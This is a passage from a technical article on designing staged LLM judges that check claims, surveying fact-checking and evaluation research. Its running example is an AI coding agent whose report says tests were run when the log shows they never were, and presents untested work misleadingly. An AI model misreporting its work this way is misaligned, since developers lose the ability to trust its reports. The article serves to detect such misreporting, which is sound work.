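| An OpenAI model with web search | 98.0% | 84.9% |
| SAFE, which reads only search snippets | 94.0% | 81.8% |
| The two students with each other | 93.5% | 92.5% |

There are so few claims that the staged judge's three-point lead over the OpenAI model on the second question amounts to about four of them. Its lead over SAFE has a clearer cause, since in half of the cases where the staged judge was right about the content and SAFE was wrong, SAFE had too little of the source to judge the claim.

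In a second check, one person reviewed 100 of the judge's decisions on legal claims and agreed with 94% of those about the source and 86% of those about the content. The reviewer saw each decision before saying whether it was right, which may have encouraged agreement. People who validate a judge also need some information withheld, in this case the judge's decision until they have made their own.

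Most disagreements about content were about how strict to be. The judge rejected a claim about a psychology book because the sample classroom questions it attributed to the book weren't there, while people accepted them as a fair application of the book's ideas. In a trademark case, the judge was more lenient and accepted a general rule about puns that, according to the reviewer, went further than the court's opinion. The prompt's rule for borderline cases, which was to answer "no" if any part of a claim lacked support, had reduced the room for judgement without removing it.

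Other judges treat minor errors differently. Akbar and colleagues label a claim with a minor error "partially supported". For example, if an article reports that revenue rose "according to the company" and a summary states the rise as fact, the summary's claim is partially supported. This label preserves some information about how serious an error is, but it adds a boundary on which judges can disagree. For the agent's report, a strict rule is probably better, because a developer who reads that "every test passed" needs to know if even one did not.

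### Designing the error labels

The two claims that the log contradicts now go to the categorisation prompt. *HalluPeer* (2026), a benchmark of false statements in scientific peer reviews, requires that annotators can tell its detailed error types apart, that types at the same level are about equally specific, and that each definition is concrete enough to apply. Its broad category for wrong numbers, for example, contains narrower types for wrong years and mismatched statistics.

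The ten error types that Akbar and colleagues defined show how hard the first requirement is to meet. The researchers acknowledge that "reasoning error" is hard to distinguish from "context-based meaning error", as is "false concatenation" (wrongly combining facts about different things) from "overgeneralisation". People put 48 of the 87 errors in the test set under "other", so the more specific labels describe fewer than half of the errors. An "other" label is still useful, because without it the judge has to force unfamiliar errors into categories that don't fit.

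The judge must also be able to choose a label from the evidence in its prompt. The log can show that the agent never ran the tests, but not whether it was lying or confused, so a judge asked to choose between "lie" and "mistake" would be guessing. Ravichander and colleagues sort errors by their likely origin, which requires evidence about what was in the model's training data. A judge that has only the claim and a reference text can't apply those categories.

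Applied to the running example, these points suggest a revised prompt:

```
The log appears to contradict this claim. Choose the first label
that fits.
1. UNFINISHED WORK: the agent began the action and did not finish
   it, and the claim presents it as done.
2. EXAGGERATION: the agent finished the action, but the claim
   overstates its size or effect.
3. FABRICATION: the log contains no such action.
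4. OTHER: the claim is false in another way. Describe how.
5. NO ERROR: the evidence does not contradict the claim.
```

Claim: {claim}
Evidence: {evidence}
```

The order of the labels settles borderline cases. Suppose the agent had started the test suite, stopped it halfway, and reported a full run. "Unfinished work" would fit, but so would "fabrication", because the log contains no full run. Every judge should choose "unfinished work", because the rule is to use the first label that fits. The more general label comes later so that judges don't apply it to cases that a specific one describes better.

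### A true but misleading claim

The original categorisation prompt opened with "The log contradicts this claim" and offered three kinds of error. Such a prompt presupposes an error, so categorisation should follow verification.

Claim 4 in the agent's report, "The agent wrote four new tests", shows the danger of skipping verification. The claim is true, because the log contains a new file with four tests, but it is misleading, because the agent never ran them and a reader would probably assume that they pass. If a developer sent this claim straight to the original prompt, none of the three labels would fit. A model that has to choose would probably pick "Unfinished work", the closest label, because the tests were never run. The record would then list three false claims instead of two.

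If verification comes first, claim 4 gets the verdict "supported" and never reaches the categorisation prompt. A "no error" label would also have prevented the mistake, but "other" alone would not, because it means an error of some other kind. Prompts that find and classify errors in a single call often include an equivalent of "no error". *TQLite* (2026) has both "other" and "no-error" categories for evaluating translations, and *Rubric-as-Experts* (2026) tells the model to return an empty list when a translation contains no errors. In a staged judge, "no error" is best treated as a disagreement between stages, and the claim sent back for another check rather than cleared.

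The misleading impression should still be checked, but with a separate prompt. For each supported claim, the judge could identify what a reader would naturally assume and send that assumption to verification as a new item. For claim 4, a reader would assume that the new tests pass, but the log contains no run that could establish this. This approach would keep the literal meaning of "supported" and still warn the developer.

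### Finding an error and naming it

Published judges are much better at finding errors than at naming them. Akbar and colleagues tell their judge to decide first whether a claim has support, and to name an error type only if it doesn't. Their best version scored an F1 of 0.75 for detecting unsupported claims. The average F1 for naming the error was 0.33 across the ten types, or 0.58 when types were weighted by how common they were.

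The figure is lower partly because two of the types had only one example each. Choosing among ten labels is also harder than choosing between two. The researchers also point to low agreement between human annotators, whose kappa for error types was 0.45. But the annotators' kappa for the main verdicts was almost the same, at 0.44, so their disagreement can't be the whole explanation.

Translation research offers a larger test. Under a scheme called Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), annotators mark each error in a translation and give it a category and a severity. Almaghout, Federmann and Gao (2026), in *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation*, compared four models with people on English-to-German and Chinese-to-English translations. The figures are F1 scores for agreement with a human annotator:

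| What has to match | Another person | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-OSS-120B | DeepSeek-V3.1 | Qwen3.5-397B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Location, whatever the category | 0.51 | 0.43 | 0.44 | 0.39 | 0.39 |
| Location and "mistranslation" | 0.37 | 0.35 | 0.37 | 0.32 | 0.34 |
| Location and "omission" | 0.36 | 0.30 | 0.14 | 0.06 | 0.15 |
| Location and "grammar" | 0.18 | 0.19 | 0.10 | 0.13 | 0.16 |
| Location and "punctuation" | 0.28 | 0.04 | 0.06 | 0.02 | 0.03 |

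The models came close to human agreement on mistranslation, the most common category, but fell far behind it on punctuation. The lower rows don't measure only how well a judge labels errors, because a judge also loses points there for missing an error. A cleaner test would give every judge the same list of errors and ask only for the categories, as the categorisation stage does.

Recognising error-free translations was harder still. Human annotators agreed on which passages had no errors with an F1 of only 0.10, and the models scored between 0.00 and 0.15. The passages were long, and annotators often disagreed about whether a small flaw counted as an error.

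Both studies measured detection and naming separately, but the models did both tasks in a single call. The results show that naming an error is harder than detecting one, but not whether a separate prompt would make naming easier. Meanwhile, a developer could reasonably act on a "contradicted" verdict and treat the error label as a rough guide.

### From many verdicts to one result

The record now has ten verdicts and two labels, but the developer may want one result, such as whether to accept the report. The simplest method is to count the supported claims, which gives 8 out of 10, but the developer also needs a rule for claims that the judge couldn't settle. If the verdict on claim 8 had been "unknown", the score would be 7 out of 10 with unknowns counted against the report, or 7 out of 9 (78%) with them excluded. Fan and colleagues exclude unverifiable claims from their hallucination rate,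 while Akbar and colleagues count every label other than "supported" against the response. Rates from the two judges are therefore not comparable, even on the same text.

Weights let serious errors count for more. The standard MQM formula gives a translation a penalty of

$$5 \times \text{major errors} + 1 \times \text{minor errors} + 0.1 \times \text{punctuation errors}$$

If both false claims in the agent's report are major errors, the penalty is 10. A report with ten trivial errors, such as slightly wrong line counts, would get the same penalty, although a developer would much prefer the second report. The low weight for minor errors does limit the effect of unreliable verdicts. In the translation study, the models' agreement with people had an F1 of 0.12 to 0.17 for minor errors and 0.31 to 0.43 for major ones. But as Almaghout and colleagues point out, minor errors increasingly decide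 the ranking as translation systems improve.

A veto rule rejects the whole text if a single check fails. Theologitis and colleagues used one to clean the model-written claims in their benchmark. Three judges from different companies answered two to four yes-or-no questions about each claim, and a single objection was enough to discard it. The prompt also told the judges, "If you are unsure, answer no." The process removed about 14% of the claims. On 150 claims that people had also checked, the judges caught all four faulty ones, though four is too few to establish a catch rate.

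Discarding some good claims did the researchers little harm, because a model could write more. Rejecting an honest report is a bigger problem for a developer, and false alarms accumulate when any single claim can veto a report. A compromise would be to give a veto only to the claims that matter most, such as those about tests, and count failures among the rest.

The last option is another LLM call that reads the record and writes an overall verdict. It can make connections that a formula would miss, such as that claim 4 matters less because claim 5 is false. Translation annotators do something similar in Error Span Annotation, where they mark errors and their severity and then choose the score themselves. But the final call is again a holistic judge, with a shorter text to read, and it could find reasons to reject the verdicts it receives.

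### The argument against a combined score

In *When the Judge Should Not Decide*, Zhang, Goel and Ahmad (2026) object to combined scores in general. Their example is a chain of reasoning about the capital of the country that hosted the 2022 World Cup. The first step correctly names Qatar, the second gives Qatar's capital as Dubai, and the third concludes that the answer is Dubai. The logic is sound, but the second step is false. A single quality score can't show both, and a fluent chain like this one may score well.

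Splitting the score seems to solve the problem. The researchers scored each step on seven qualities, including logical validity and factual support, and combined them with fixed weights:

$$\bar R = \sum_{i=1}^{7} w_i R_i$$

Logic and factual support each had a weight of 0.20, and the other five criteria shared the remaining 0.60. Suppose the false step scores 1 for logic, 0.1 for factual support and 0.8 for each of the other five. Its combined score is 0.20 + 0.02 + 0.48 = 0.70, which looks fairly good.

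The researchers anticipated this and added a gate. If logic or factual support falls below 0.5, the step gets the lower of those two scores, which here is 0.1. But they then averaged the step scores, so if the other two steps score 0.9, the chain scores 0.63 and the false step is mostly hidden again. They write that a scheme that ends in one number "reinherits the conflation it was built to remove".

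A small model trained with the gated score as its reward did no better than one trained with a standard reward. This result fits the argument but doesn't prove it, because the training runs were short and noisy. The researchers warn against reading much into small differences between the runs.

Their alternative leaves the signals separate and limits what the judge may overrule. A model produces several candidate answers to a question, and the most common one, *m*, is the default. The judge prefers an answer *s*, and a further call works out a fresh answer *r*. An answer counts as certified if it appears word for word in the retrieved documents. The system then returns

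$$\begin{cases} r & \text{if } r \text{ is certified and neither } m \text{ nor } s \text{ is} \\ s & \text{if } s \text{ is certified and } m \text{ is not} \\ m & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

For arithmetic, the system instead returns the fresh answer if it comes with a valid check, and the most common answer if it doesn't. The researchers compared four ways of choosing from the same candidates, on school arithmetic problems (GSM8K) and on questions that require facts from several documents (HotpotQA):

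| Method | GSM8K, 500 questions | HotpotQA, 300 questions | HotpotQA, 30 new questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| First candidate | 55.4% | 15.3% | 13.3% |
| Most common answer | 55.8% | 15.3% | 20.0% |
| Judge's choice | 56.8% | 15.7% | 10.0% |
| Restricted judge | 58.2% | 17.3% | 26.7% |

On the 30 new questions, the unrestricted judge was right three times and the restricted one eight times. The restricted system kept the most common answer for 22 questions and never replaced a correct answer with a wrong one.

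Zhang and colleagues attribute the gains to the limits on the judge's authority, but their restricted system also has a fresh answer that the unrestricted judge lacks. On arithmetic, its rule doesn't use the judge's preference, and on the 30 new questions, four of its eight departures from the most common answer were fresh answers. Its leads over the unrestricted judge on the two larger tests, 1.4 and 1.7 points, were not statistically significant. The models were small, with 7 billion parameters for the judge and 3 billion for the model that wrote the answers.

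Certification can also be wrong, because "Dubai" might appear in the retrieved documents without answering the question, and a correct answer in different words would fail.

A combined score can also be useful when it predicts one well-defined thing. Yu and colleagues fed their step verdicts, along with measures of the model's own confidence, into a statistical model fitted to answers already known to be right or wrong. On HotpotQA, the mean squared gap between stated confidence and actual correctness was 0.049, compared with 0.157 when they adjusted the confidence score alone. On StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions, the gap was 0.109, compared with 0.111. The step verdicts were one input among many, so their share of the improvement is unclear. Still, the weights were fitted to the outcome of interest, unlike those in a fixed average of logic and factual support.

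The idea of limiting a judge's authority also applies to the agent's report, although the experiment was about choosing between answers. A final LLM call could summarise the record and comment on clarity, but it could change a "contradicted" verdict only by quoting a log entry that code can find. A developer comparing reports from several agents could rank those with no contradicted claims by overall quality. A report with a false claim about its tests would rank below all of them, however well written it was.

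## How errors pass from one stage to the next

A false claim in the agent's report ends up with the right label only if every stage handles it correctly. Suppose extraction finds 90% of false claims, verification rejects 85% of those, and categorisation gives the right label to 80% of the rejected ones. Together these illustrative rates give 0.90 × 0.85 × 0.80 = 0.61, so the judge labels only 61% of false claims correctly. Out of 1,000 false claims in many reports, the judge would lose 388:

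| What happens to the claim | Number |
|---|---|
| Extraction leaves it out | 100 |
| Verification fails to reject it | 135 |
| Categorisation gives it the wrong label | 153 |
| It ends up with the right label | 612 |

A developer who only wants to know which claims are false can ignore the labels, and the judge then catches 76.5% of the false claims. It is better at detecting whether a report contains any false claims. The report in the worked example has two, and if the judge's errors on them are independent, it will miss both 5.5% of the time.

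### How false alarms add up

Long reports make false alarms more likely. If verification wrongly rejects 5% of true claims, and these errors are independent, an entirely true report with *n* claims gets at least one false alarm with probability

$$1 - 0.95^{n}$$

That is 34% for eight claims and 64% for twenty, so an honest agent that describes its work in more detail is more likely to have its report flagged.

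*LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) tested judges that look for facts missing from AI-written notes of medical consultations. One simple design listed about 62 facts from each consultation and flagged the note if it didn't fully cover all of them. It flagged 98.7% of the notes that had nothing wrong with them. If the checks were independent, a false alarm rate of just under 7% per fact would be enough to produce that result. The list caused much of the problem because it included facts that no real note would record.

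Small inconsistencies also add up. If each verdict has a 98% chance of repeating, the chance that all of them repeat is 82% for ten verdicts and 67% for twenty. A score that combines many verdicts can still be steady. Fox and colleagues paired flawed notes with clean copies and measured how often a judge gave the flawed note the lower score, counting ties as half. Across three runs, their two-stage judge scored between 0.771 and 0.801. Their best holistic judge scored between 0.531 and 0.649, even though it combined eight answers for each note. This is direct evidence that a staged judge can be steadier than a holistic one, but only for a score over 131 pairs, not for the verdict on any single fact.

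### What correlated errors change

Multiplying the three stages' rates is exact if the developer measures each rate on the claims that the previous stage passes on. If the developer tests each stage separately on all kinds of false claims, the multiplication assumes that the stages' errors are independent. They may not be, because a vague claim could be hard both to extract and to verify. Verification would then have missed some of the claims that extraction loses. With rates of 90%, 85% and 80%, the share of false claims labelled correctly could range from 55%, if no two stages fail on the same claim, to 80%, if categorisation would also fail on every claim that the earlier stages miss.

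Correlation matters more for false alarms within a report. The same model checks every claim against the same log, so if it misreads the log's format, it might reject several true claims at once. The table shows the chance of at least one false alarm in an entirely true report, with the 5% error rate unchanged:

| Correlation between errors | 8 claims | 20 claims |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 34% | 64% |
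| 0.3 | 18% | 25% |
| 1 | 5% | 5% |

The middle row uses the beta-binomial distribution, a standard model for correlated yes-or-no outcomes. The average number of false alarms is the same in every row, but correlated errors affect fewer reports, with more false alarms in each. If errors were correlated, a developer who rejects a report over one contradicted claim would reject fewer honest reports, but a developer who compares agents by their share of supported claims would see some honest agents get very low scores.

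### Which errors a later stage can repair

Some errors get a second chance and others don't:

| Error | Can a later stage repair it? |
|---|---|
| Extraction lists an opinion as a claim | Yes, verification can answer "unknown" |
| Extraction lists a claim the agent never made | Only if a later stage compares it with the report |
| Extraction misses a claim | Only if a later stage looks for claims in the report |
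| Verification rejects a true claim | Yes, categorisation can answer "no error" |
| Verification accepts a false claim | No, because the claim never reaches categorisation |

*The Warrant Gap* makes the same point about missed material in fact-checking. A verifier can keep, downgrade or rescue what extraction selected, but it can't add what extraction left out. A judge that passes only rejected claims to the next stage can correct wrong rejections but not wrong acceptances. That suits a developer who worries most about false alarms, but one who worries most about missed falsehoods should also recheck some accepted claims.

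### Weak and strong verifiers

By 2024, researchers disagreed about whether splitting a claim before checking it helped. *MiniCheck* (2024), which introduced a small fact-checking model of the same name, found almost no change for GPT-4 and mixed results for specialised models. Hu, Long and Wang (2024), in *Decomposition Dilemmas*, tried to explain the disagreement. Their pipeline split a text, searched for evidence on each part, scored each part and combined the scores. They compared three extraction prompts with checking the text whole, and the table below gives results for two of the three. The figures are balanced accuracy, the average of a judge's accuracy on supported and on unsupported texts, for which guessing gives 50%:

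| Texts | Verifier | Whole text | FActScore's prompt | VeriScore's prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia claims (WiCE) | AlignScore | 54.8% | 56.9% | 52.2% |
| Wikipedia claims (WiCE) | MiniCheck | 80.0% | 71.1% | 74.7% |
| ChatGPT answers (FELM) | MiniCheck | 56.8% | 56.3% | 59.0% |
| ChatGPT answers (FELM) | GPT-4o-mini | 65.3% | 57.9% | 67.3% |

Hu and colleagues conclude that splitting tends to help weak verifiers and hurt strong ones. The table shows exceptions, since VeriScore's prompt hurt the weakest verifier and helped GPT-4o-mini.

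Their explanation is a trade-off between easier questions and additional errors:

$$A_{\text{whole}} = A(k_o)(1-e_r), \qquad A_{\text{split}} = A(k_d)(1-E_d)(1-E_r)$$

*A*(*k*) is the verifier's accuracy on a text of complexity *k*. The whole text has complexity *k*ₒ, and its parts have complexity *k*_d. The chance of a faulty search is *e*ᵣ for the whole text and accumulates to *E*ᵣ across the parts. *E*_d is the chance of splitting the text incorrectly.

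Suppose *e*ᵣ is 5%, *E*ᵣ is 15% and *E*_d is 10%. If splitting raises a weak verifier's accuracy from 70% on whole texts to 90% on parts, overall accuracy rises slightly, from 66.5% to 68.9%. If it raises a strong verifier's accuracy from 88% to 93%, overall accuracy falls from 83.6% to 71.1%, because splitting helps the strong verifier less but adds just as many errors. Hu and colleagues didn't measure the error terms separately, so the formula explains their results but can't predict whether splitting will help a particular judge.

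In a test of the trade-off, GPT-4o split texts into a fixed number of parts. For texts with one claim, F1 fell from 0.94 without splitting to 0.85 with nine parts. For texts with nine claims, it rose from 0.62 to 0.73 with six parts, then fell back to 0.62 with nine. The judge of the agent's report receives a complete log and doesn't have to search for evidence, so *E*ᵣ should be small, which would give it an advantage over a web fact-checker.

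### Matching the evidence to each claim

*The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification*, from February 2026, offers another explanation for the conflicting results. The researchers collected 399 complex claims posted on Twitter during five breaking news events. GPT-3.5 split them into 1,169 sub-claims, with manual checks. Annotators labelled each sub-claim true, false or unverified, using news articles from within two days of the event, and marked the passages that determined the label.

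Qwen3-14B then decided whether each original claim was true or false. With the claim and all its evidence, but no sub-claims, it had a macro-F1 (the average of its F1 for true and for false claims) of 0.564. Adding sub-claims gave these results:

| Labels on the sub-claims | All the evidence repeated for each sub-claim | Only the matching passage for each |
|---|---|---|
| Correct labels | 0.587 | 0.627 |
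| No labels | 0.581 | 0.549 |
| Labels predicted by Qwen3-14B | 0.434 | 0.596 |

Splitting clearly helped only when the labels were correct and each sub-claim came with its own passage. With predicted labels and matching passages, the score was also above 0.564, but the gain was about as large as the variation between runs. With predicted labels and repeated evidence, splitting did serious harm. A plausible reason is that a model can detect a wrong label more easily when the relevant passage is beside it.

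The researchers also tried unlabelled sub-claims with repeated evidence on two other datasets. The score fell from 0.755 to 0.688 on MMM-Fact, which covers many subjects, and changed little on COVID-Fact.

Even with correct labels and matching passages, Qwen3-14B reached only 0.627, so the final step makes many errors of its own. Some of these may have been unavoidable, since the correct verdict on a rumour could depend on facts that emerged later. One model made all the final decisions, and the test set for the predicted labels had only 240 sub-claims. Still, the results suggest that any final call that reads the agent's record should receive the deciding log entry beside each verdict, as in the worked example, rather than the whole log repeated ten times.

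### Training a model to split claims

Most extraction prompts are not tailored to the model that will check the claims. In *Optimizing Decomposition for Optimal Claim Verification*, Lu, Ziems and colleagues (2025) trained a small network to decide whether to split each claim further. They rewarded the network when splitting made the verifier more confident, measured by the gap between its probabilities for "true" and "false". Accuracy was on average 12 percentage points higher than with existing splitting methods. Confidence correlated strongly with accuracy in their tests (0.88), but rewarding it is risky because a verifier can also be confident about trivial claims such as "The test suite exists".

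*Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* trained an 8-billion-parameter model to split text into claims, rewarding it for leading the verifier to the correct verdict, for the quality of its claims and for correct formatting. Its average F1 across six test settings was 71.8%, compared with 69.8% for the same model without training, using VeriScore's prompt. The method of Lu and colleagues scored about 66%, lower than the untrained model. Their method was tested with different models, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of splitting, but it suggests that gains from a trained splitter may not carry over to new texts and verifiers.

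Zheng and Lee (2025), in *Reasoning-CV*, propose removing the extraction stage. They point out that splitting a claim badly can lead to the wrong final verdict even if the judge checks every part correctly. They tested the MiniCheck model with and without splitting, and splitting lowered its score by 4.2 points on claims that link two facts, 10.0 points on those that link three and 13.9 points on those that link four.

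The growing loss is expected if a claim passes only when every part passes, because each part adds a chance of a false rejection. Hu and colleagues had found that splitting helps with complex texts, but they combined scores differently, and their complex texts were made of separate claims. The facts in Zheng and Lee's claims depend on one another, so splitting them can break the links between them.

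Zheng and Lee trained an 8-billion-parameter model to reason through the whole claim in one call. It averaged 82.1%, compared with 68.7% for a pipeline based on FActScore. The model scored 70.9% before it was trained on claims from the same datasets, so much of its lead came from that training.

### Faults in the code between stages

Ordinary code reads each model's reply and passes the result to the next stage, and a mistake in that code can produce what looks like a finding. Aamir and Bin Adil (2026), in *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs*, studied whether small models abandon correct answers when a user challenges them. An LLM judge graded each answer as CORRECT, INCORRECT, RETRACTED or UNCLEAR. The first results for a 1.5-billion-parameter model showed 190 CORRECT, 0 INCORRECT, 10 RETRACTED and 0 UNCLEAR. The model's accuracy before any challenge was apparently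 100%.

The researchers knew this was impossible because they had read transcripts with wrong answers. Their code had looked for the word "CORRECT" first, and "INCORRECT" contains it, so the code counted both verdicts as correct. They fixed this by testing for "INCORRECT" first and matching whole words only. Because they had saved the transcripts, they only had to repeat the grading. In a later screening, the same model answered 46.6% of questions correctly.

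It is safer to put the verdict in a separate field and read only that field than to search the whole response for a label. Matching whole words can confuse "SUPPORTED" with "NOT SUPPORTED", because the second label contains the first. The labels in the worked example don't overlap, but the fuller verification prompt asks for evidence before the answer, and the evidence may include a word that is also a label. If the model writes "the claim is not supported by any log entry" and then "CONTRADICTED", code that ignores capitals and takes the first matching word will record "SUPPORTED".

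The code also needs a rule for replies it can't read. In one of Fox and colleagues' tests, the code couldn't read 14 of 1,214 replies and counted them as notes without a flag. Counting them this way hardly affects an average, but in the agent's report it could let a false claim through. The code should record a technical failure instead, and check that ten claims produce ten verdicts with matching numbers.

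Aamir and Bin Adil recommend looking for impossible results, such as a count of zero for an outcome known to occur, before trusting any label. This catches large faults like theirs but would probably miss a parser that misreads one verdict in twenty. A developer can find smaller faults by running claims with known answers through the whole pipeline.

### Testing one stage at a time

A wrong final verdict doesn't show which stage failed. *Small Models, Big Results* (2025) traces errors through a two-stage system that summarises a user's actions on websites and then works out what the user wanted. When a fact was missing from the final answer, the researchers checked the summary. If the fact was there, the second stage had dropped it; otherwise the first stage had missed it. They also traced invented facts this way and found that the two stages contributed similar amounts of error. A developer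 could use the same method to trace a missed false claim through the agent's record.

Testing a stage on correct inputs shows how well it performs when earlier stages have made no errors. Fox and colleagues tested extraction on invented consultations for which people had already listed the facts, and the extractor recovered 646 of the 650 facts. This figure slightly overstates its performance, because an automated check had already rejected 3 of its 30 lists.

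A judge can extract facts well and still give a poor final verdict. One three-stage judge checked about 38 facts per note, so a single missing fact barely changed the note's average. Clean notes covered 95.3% of the facts and flawed notes covered 92.9%. Flagging notes with a low average caught 7.6% of the flawed ones, while flagging any note that lacked a critical fact caught 20.6%, using the same verdicts and with the same 2.1% false alarm rate. The loss came from how the judge combined its verdicts, so testing only extraction and verification would have missed it.

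Testing a later stage on correct inputs can also make it look better than it will be in use. In *The Alignment Bottleneck*, replacing correct labels with predicted ones lowered the score from 0.587 to 0.434 when the model received all the evidence for each sub-claim. The size of such a drop measures how much the earlier stage's errors affect the later one. For the agent's report, the developer could run verification on claims written by a person, then on the extractor's claims, and compare the final verdicts.

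The score for a single stage also needs a baseline. *Factcheck-Bench* (2023), an early benchmark that evaluated fact-checking step by step, included a test of whether a sentence was worth checking. Answering "yes" every time would have been right for 277 of 311 sentences, or 89%.

Comparing models by stage can change their ranking. *Towards Comprehensive Stage-wise Benchmarking of Large Language Models in Fact-Checking* (Lin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 models on extracting claims, finding evidence and reaching a verdict, with a panel of four LLM judges comparing their work. Gemini 2.5 Pro reached the correct verdict most often (66.5%) but ranked fourth for the whole process, while DeepSeek-R1 ranked second with 55.1% correct verdicts.

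These rankings reflect the panel's preferences, which matched people's in 75% of a sample of 100 comparisons. Each model also worked from its own claims and evidence, so a low rating for a later stage might come from a mistake in an earlier one. To choose the best model for each stage of a judge, a developer would have to give every candidate the same inputs.

### Showing later stages the report

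If the verification prompt included the agent's report as well as the claim, the model could detect when the extractor had changed the meaning of the agent's words. But the prompt would then also contain the report's reassuring tone, which extraction was meant to remove. Including only the sentence each claim came from avoids most of that problem.

Neither change recovers a missed claim, because the prompt still covers only one listed item. Fox and colleagues' results suggest that models would do poorly if another prompt had them compare the whole report with the list and look for missing claims. Across eight holistic designs, judges ranked a flawed note below its clean copy 79% to 94% of the time when the flaw was added or altered content, but only 50% to 63% of the time when it was a missing fact (chance is 50%). A better prompt would give the model one sentence of the report at a time,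 along with the claims extracted from it, and have it check whether those claims cover everything in the sentence.

### Letting a stage abstain

A verifier that can answer "unknown" doesn't have to pass a guess to the next stage. If a verifier wrongly marks 5% of true claims as contradicted, and one contradicted claim is enough to flag a report, a true report with eight claims has a 34% chance of being flagged. If half of those errors became "unknown", and "unknown" didn't count against the report, the chance would fall to 18%.

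*The Alignment Bottleneck* compared Qwen3-14B with a smaller model trained for the task. The smaller model answered "unverified" for 35% of sub-claims, against Qwen's 15.8%, and was much worse at labelling them, with a macro-F1 of 45.8% against 56.9%. But when each sub-claim came with its matching passage, the final scores were close, at 0.584 and 0.596. The researchers conclude that abstaining limits the spread of errors. That is plausible, but the evidence is weak because the smaller model's final score varied by 0.12 between runs.

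A judge that abstains can also miss the false claims it is meant to find. The smaller model identified only 3.9% of the false sub-claims, compared with 31.4% for Qwen. A developer who allows "unknown" verdicts should therefore have someone check those claims instead of treating them as harmless.

### Sending doubtful items back

A judge can also return an item to an earlier stage. Hu and colleagues had GPT-4o check its list of claims for faults and revise the list before verification. Revision helped most where the original list was poor. On the ChatGPT answers, it raised balanced accuracy from 57.9% to 67.0% for lists made with FActScore's prompt, but only from 67.3% to 68.3% for lists made with VeriScore's.

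The verifier in *VERGE* (2026), a system that extracts symptoms of bowel cancer from clinical notes, sent back 367 of 4,033 claims for up to five rounds of revision. The label changed for 80 of them and stayed the same for 226. The system left the other 61 for a person, mostly because the label kept switching back and forth.

In 189 of the 367 cases, the extractor had reported a symptom as absent and the verifier objected that the extractor had missed evidence. So a verifier can catch omissions if the list has an entry for each thing that might be present. But at most 80 of those objections led to a settled change of label, and some of those changes may have been wrong.

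One way to choose what to send back is to pick the items that a second judge disputes. In *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (2026), an expert reviewed 100 claims that a verifier had accepted, and found errors in 3 of the 11 that a second judge had disputed (27.3%) and 2 of the 89 selected at random (2.2%). With so few errors, the true ratio between these rates is uncertain, but disputed claims were clearly a better place to look.

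The second judge should be a different model. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) found that errors in repeated runs of Qwen3 had correlations of 0.94 to 0.97, so asking the same model again would rarely expose a mistake. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models share more errors when they come from the same developer and when they are individually more accurate. Choosing another developer's model should therefore help, though less if both models are strong.

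Even a varied panel of judges can make the same mistakes. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) reports that all nine judges were wrong on 51 items, about 5% of the test, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. In about half of these shared errors, the judges wrongly answered "contradiction". If this happened with the agent's report, every judge would reject a true claim, and the claim would not be sent back because the judges agreed.

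## Whether splitting the task makes verdicts more accurate

Studies comparing split and holistic judges against human labels have produced conflicting results on whether a split judge's easier questions make up for its extra errors. Three of the studies below found splitting more accurate, one found it less accurate, and the most tightly controlled one found almost no difference. Most of them changed something besides the number of calls, such as the criteria, the wording of the rubric or how verdicts were combined.

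### Choosing the better of two answers

Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *DnA-Eval*, split the comparison of two answers by criterion. If a benchmark supplied criteria, such as helpfulness and accuracy, the judge used those. If not, the judge wrote three of its own after reading the question but not the answers. It then gave each criterion a percentage weight and scored both answers on one criterion per call. Ordinary code worked out the total for each answer *m*:

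$$f^{(m)} = \sum_{j=1}^{k} w_j\, S_j^{(m)}$$

Here *S*ⱼ is the answer's score on criterion *j*, *w*ⱼ is the weight of that criterion and *k* is the number of criteria. The answer with the higher total won, and equal totals counted as a tie.

The main baseline was each benchmark's original prompt, which asked for an overall score for each answer in one call. Testing four models from 2023 on four benchmarks gave 16 comparisons. The split judge agreed more closely with human preferences than the baseline in 13 of them, equally in two and less closely in one. On average, agreement rose by 4.6 percentage points.

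The paper's headline improvement of 39.6% is a relative gain for GPT-4 on FairEval, a set of 80 questions. On the questions where people preferred one answer, GPT-4's agreement with them rose from 42.4% to 59.1%, or 16.7 points. When the questions that people judged as ties are included, agreement rose from 46.3% to 51.3%, which is only four more questions. The percentages imply that GPT-4 matched 9 of the 14 human ties when it scored answers directly and only 2 when it used the split method.

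A weighted sum seldom produces two equal totals, so the split judge rarely declares a tie. When the researchers exclude the cases that people judged to be ties, every tie from the baseline counts as an error. Part of the 16.7 points may therefore come from declaring fewer ties rather than from better judgments. Li and colleagues offer a more favourable explanation, that GPT-4 sometimes detected small differences that people had missed.

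On the two benchmarks without supplied criteria, the split judge also had three generated criteria that the direct prompt lacked. Its average gain was 7.7 points on those benchmarks, compared with 1.5 points on the two with supplied criteria. The study didn't test a single prompt containing the three generated criteria, so the larger gain could come from having criteria rather than from splitting the task.

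Scoring each criterion separately brought no reliable gain unless code added up the scores. In another test, the researchers gave the model its own criterion scores and asked it for the overall scores. Agreement was then higher than the baseline's in seven of the 16 comparisons and lower in nine. These were older models, and current ones may be better at combining scores.

### Grading search results

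*Criteria-Based LLM Relevance Judgments* (Farzi, 2025) also split the task by criterion, but used a model to combine the grades. The task was to rate from 0 to 3 how relevant a passage is to a search query. Four calls graded the passage separately for exactness, topicality, coverage and contextual fit (whether it gives useful background). A fifth call received the query, the passage and the four grades, and returned the final label.

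The study measured success mainly by ranking. It used the judge's labels to rank competing search systems, then compared that ranking with the one from human labels. The measure is Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and −1 when one is the reverse of the other. The table compares the split judge with UMBRELA, a single prompt designed for the much larger GPT-4o:

| Judge model | 2023 queries: split / single | 2020 queries: split / single | 2019 queries: split / single |
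|---|---|---|---|
| FLAN-T5-large | 0.924 / 0.868 | 0.867 / 0.717 | 0.923 / 0.862 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.952 / 0.931 | 0.871 / 0.870 | 0.871 / 0.894 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.952 / 0.946 | 0.927 / 0.911 | 0.856 / 0.869 |

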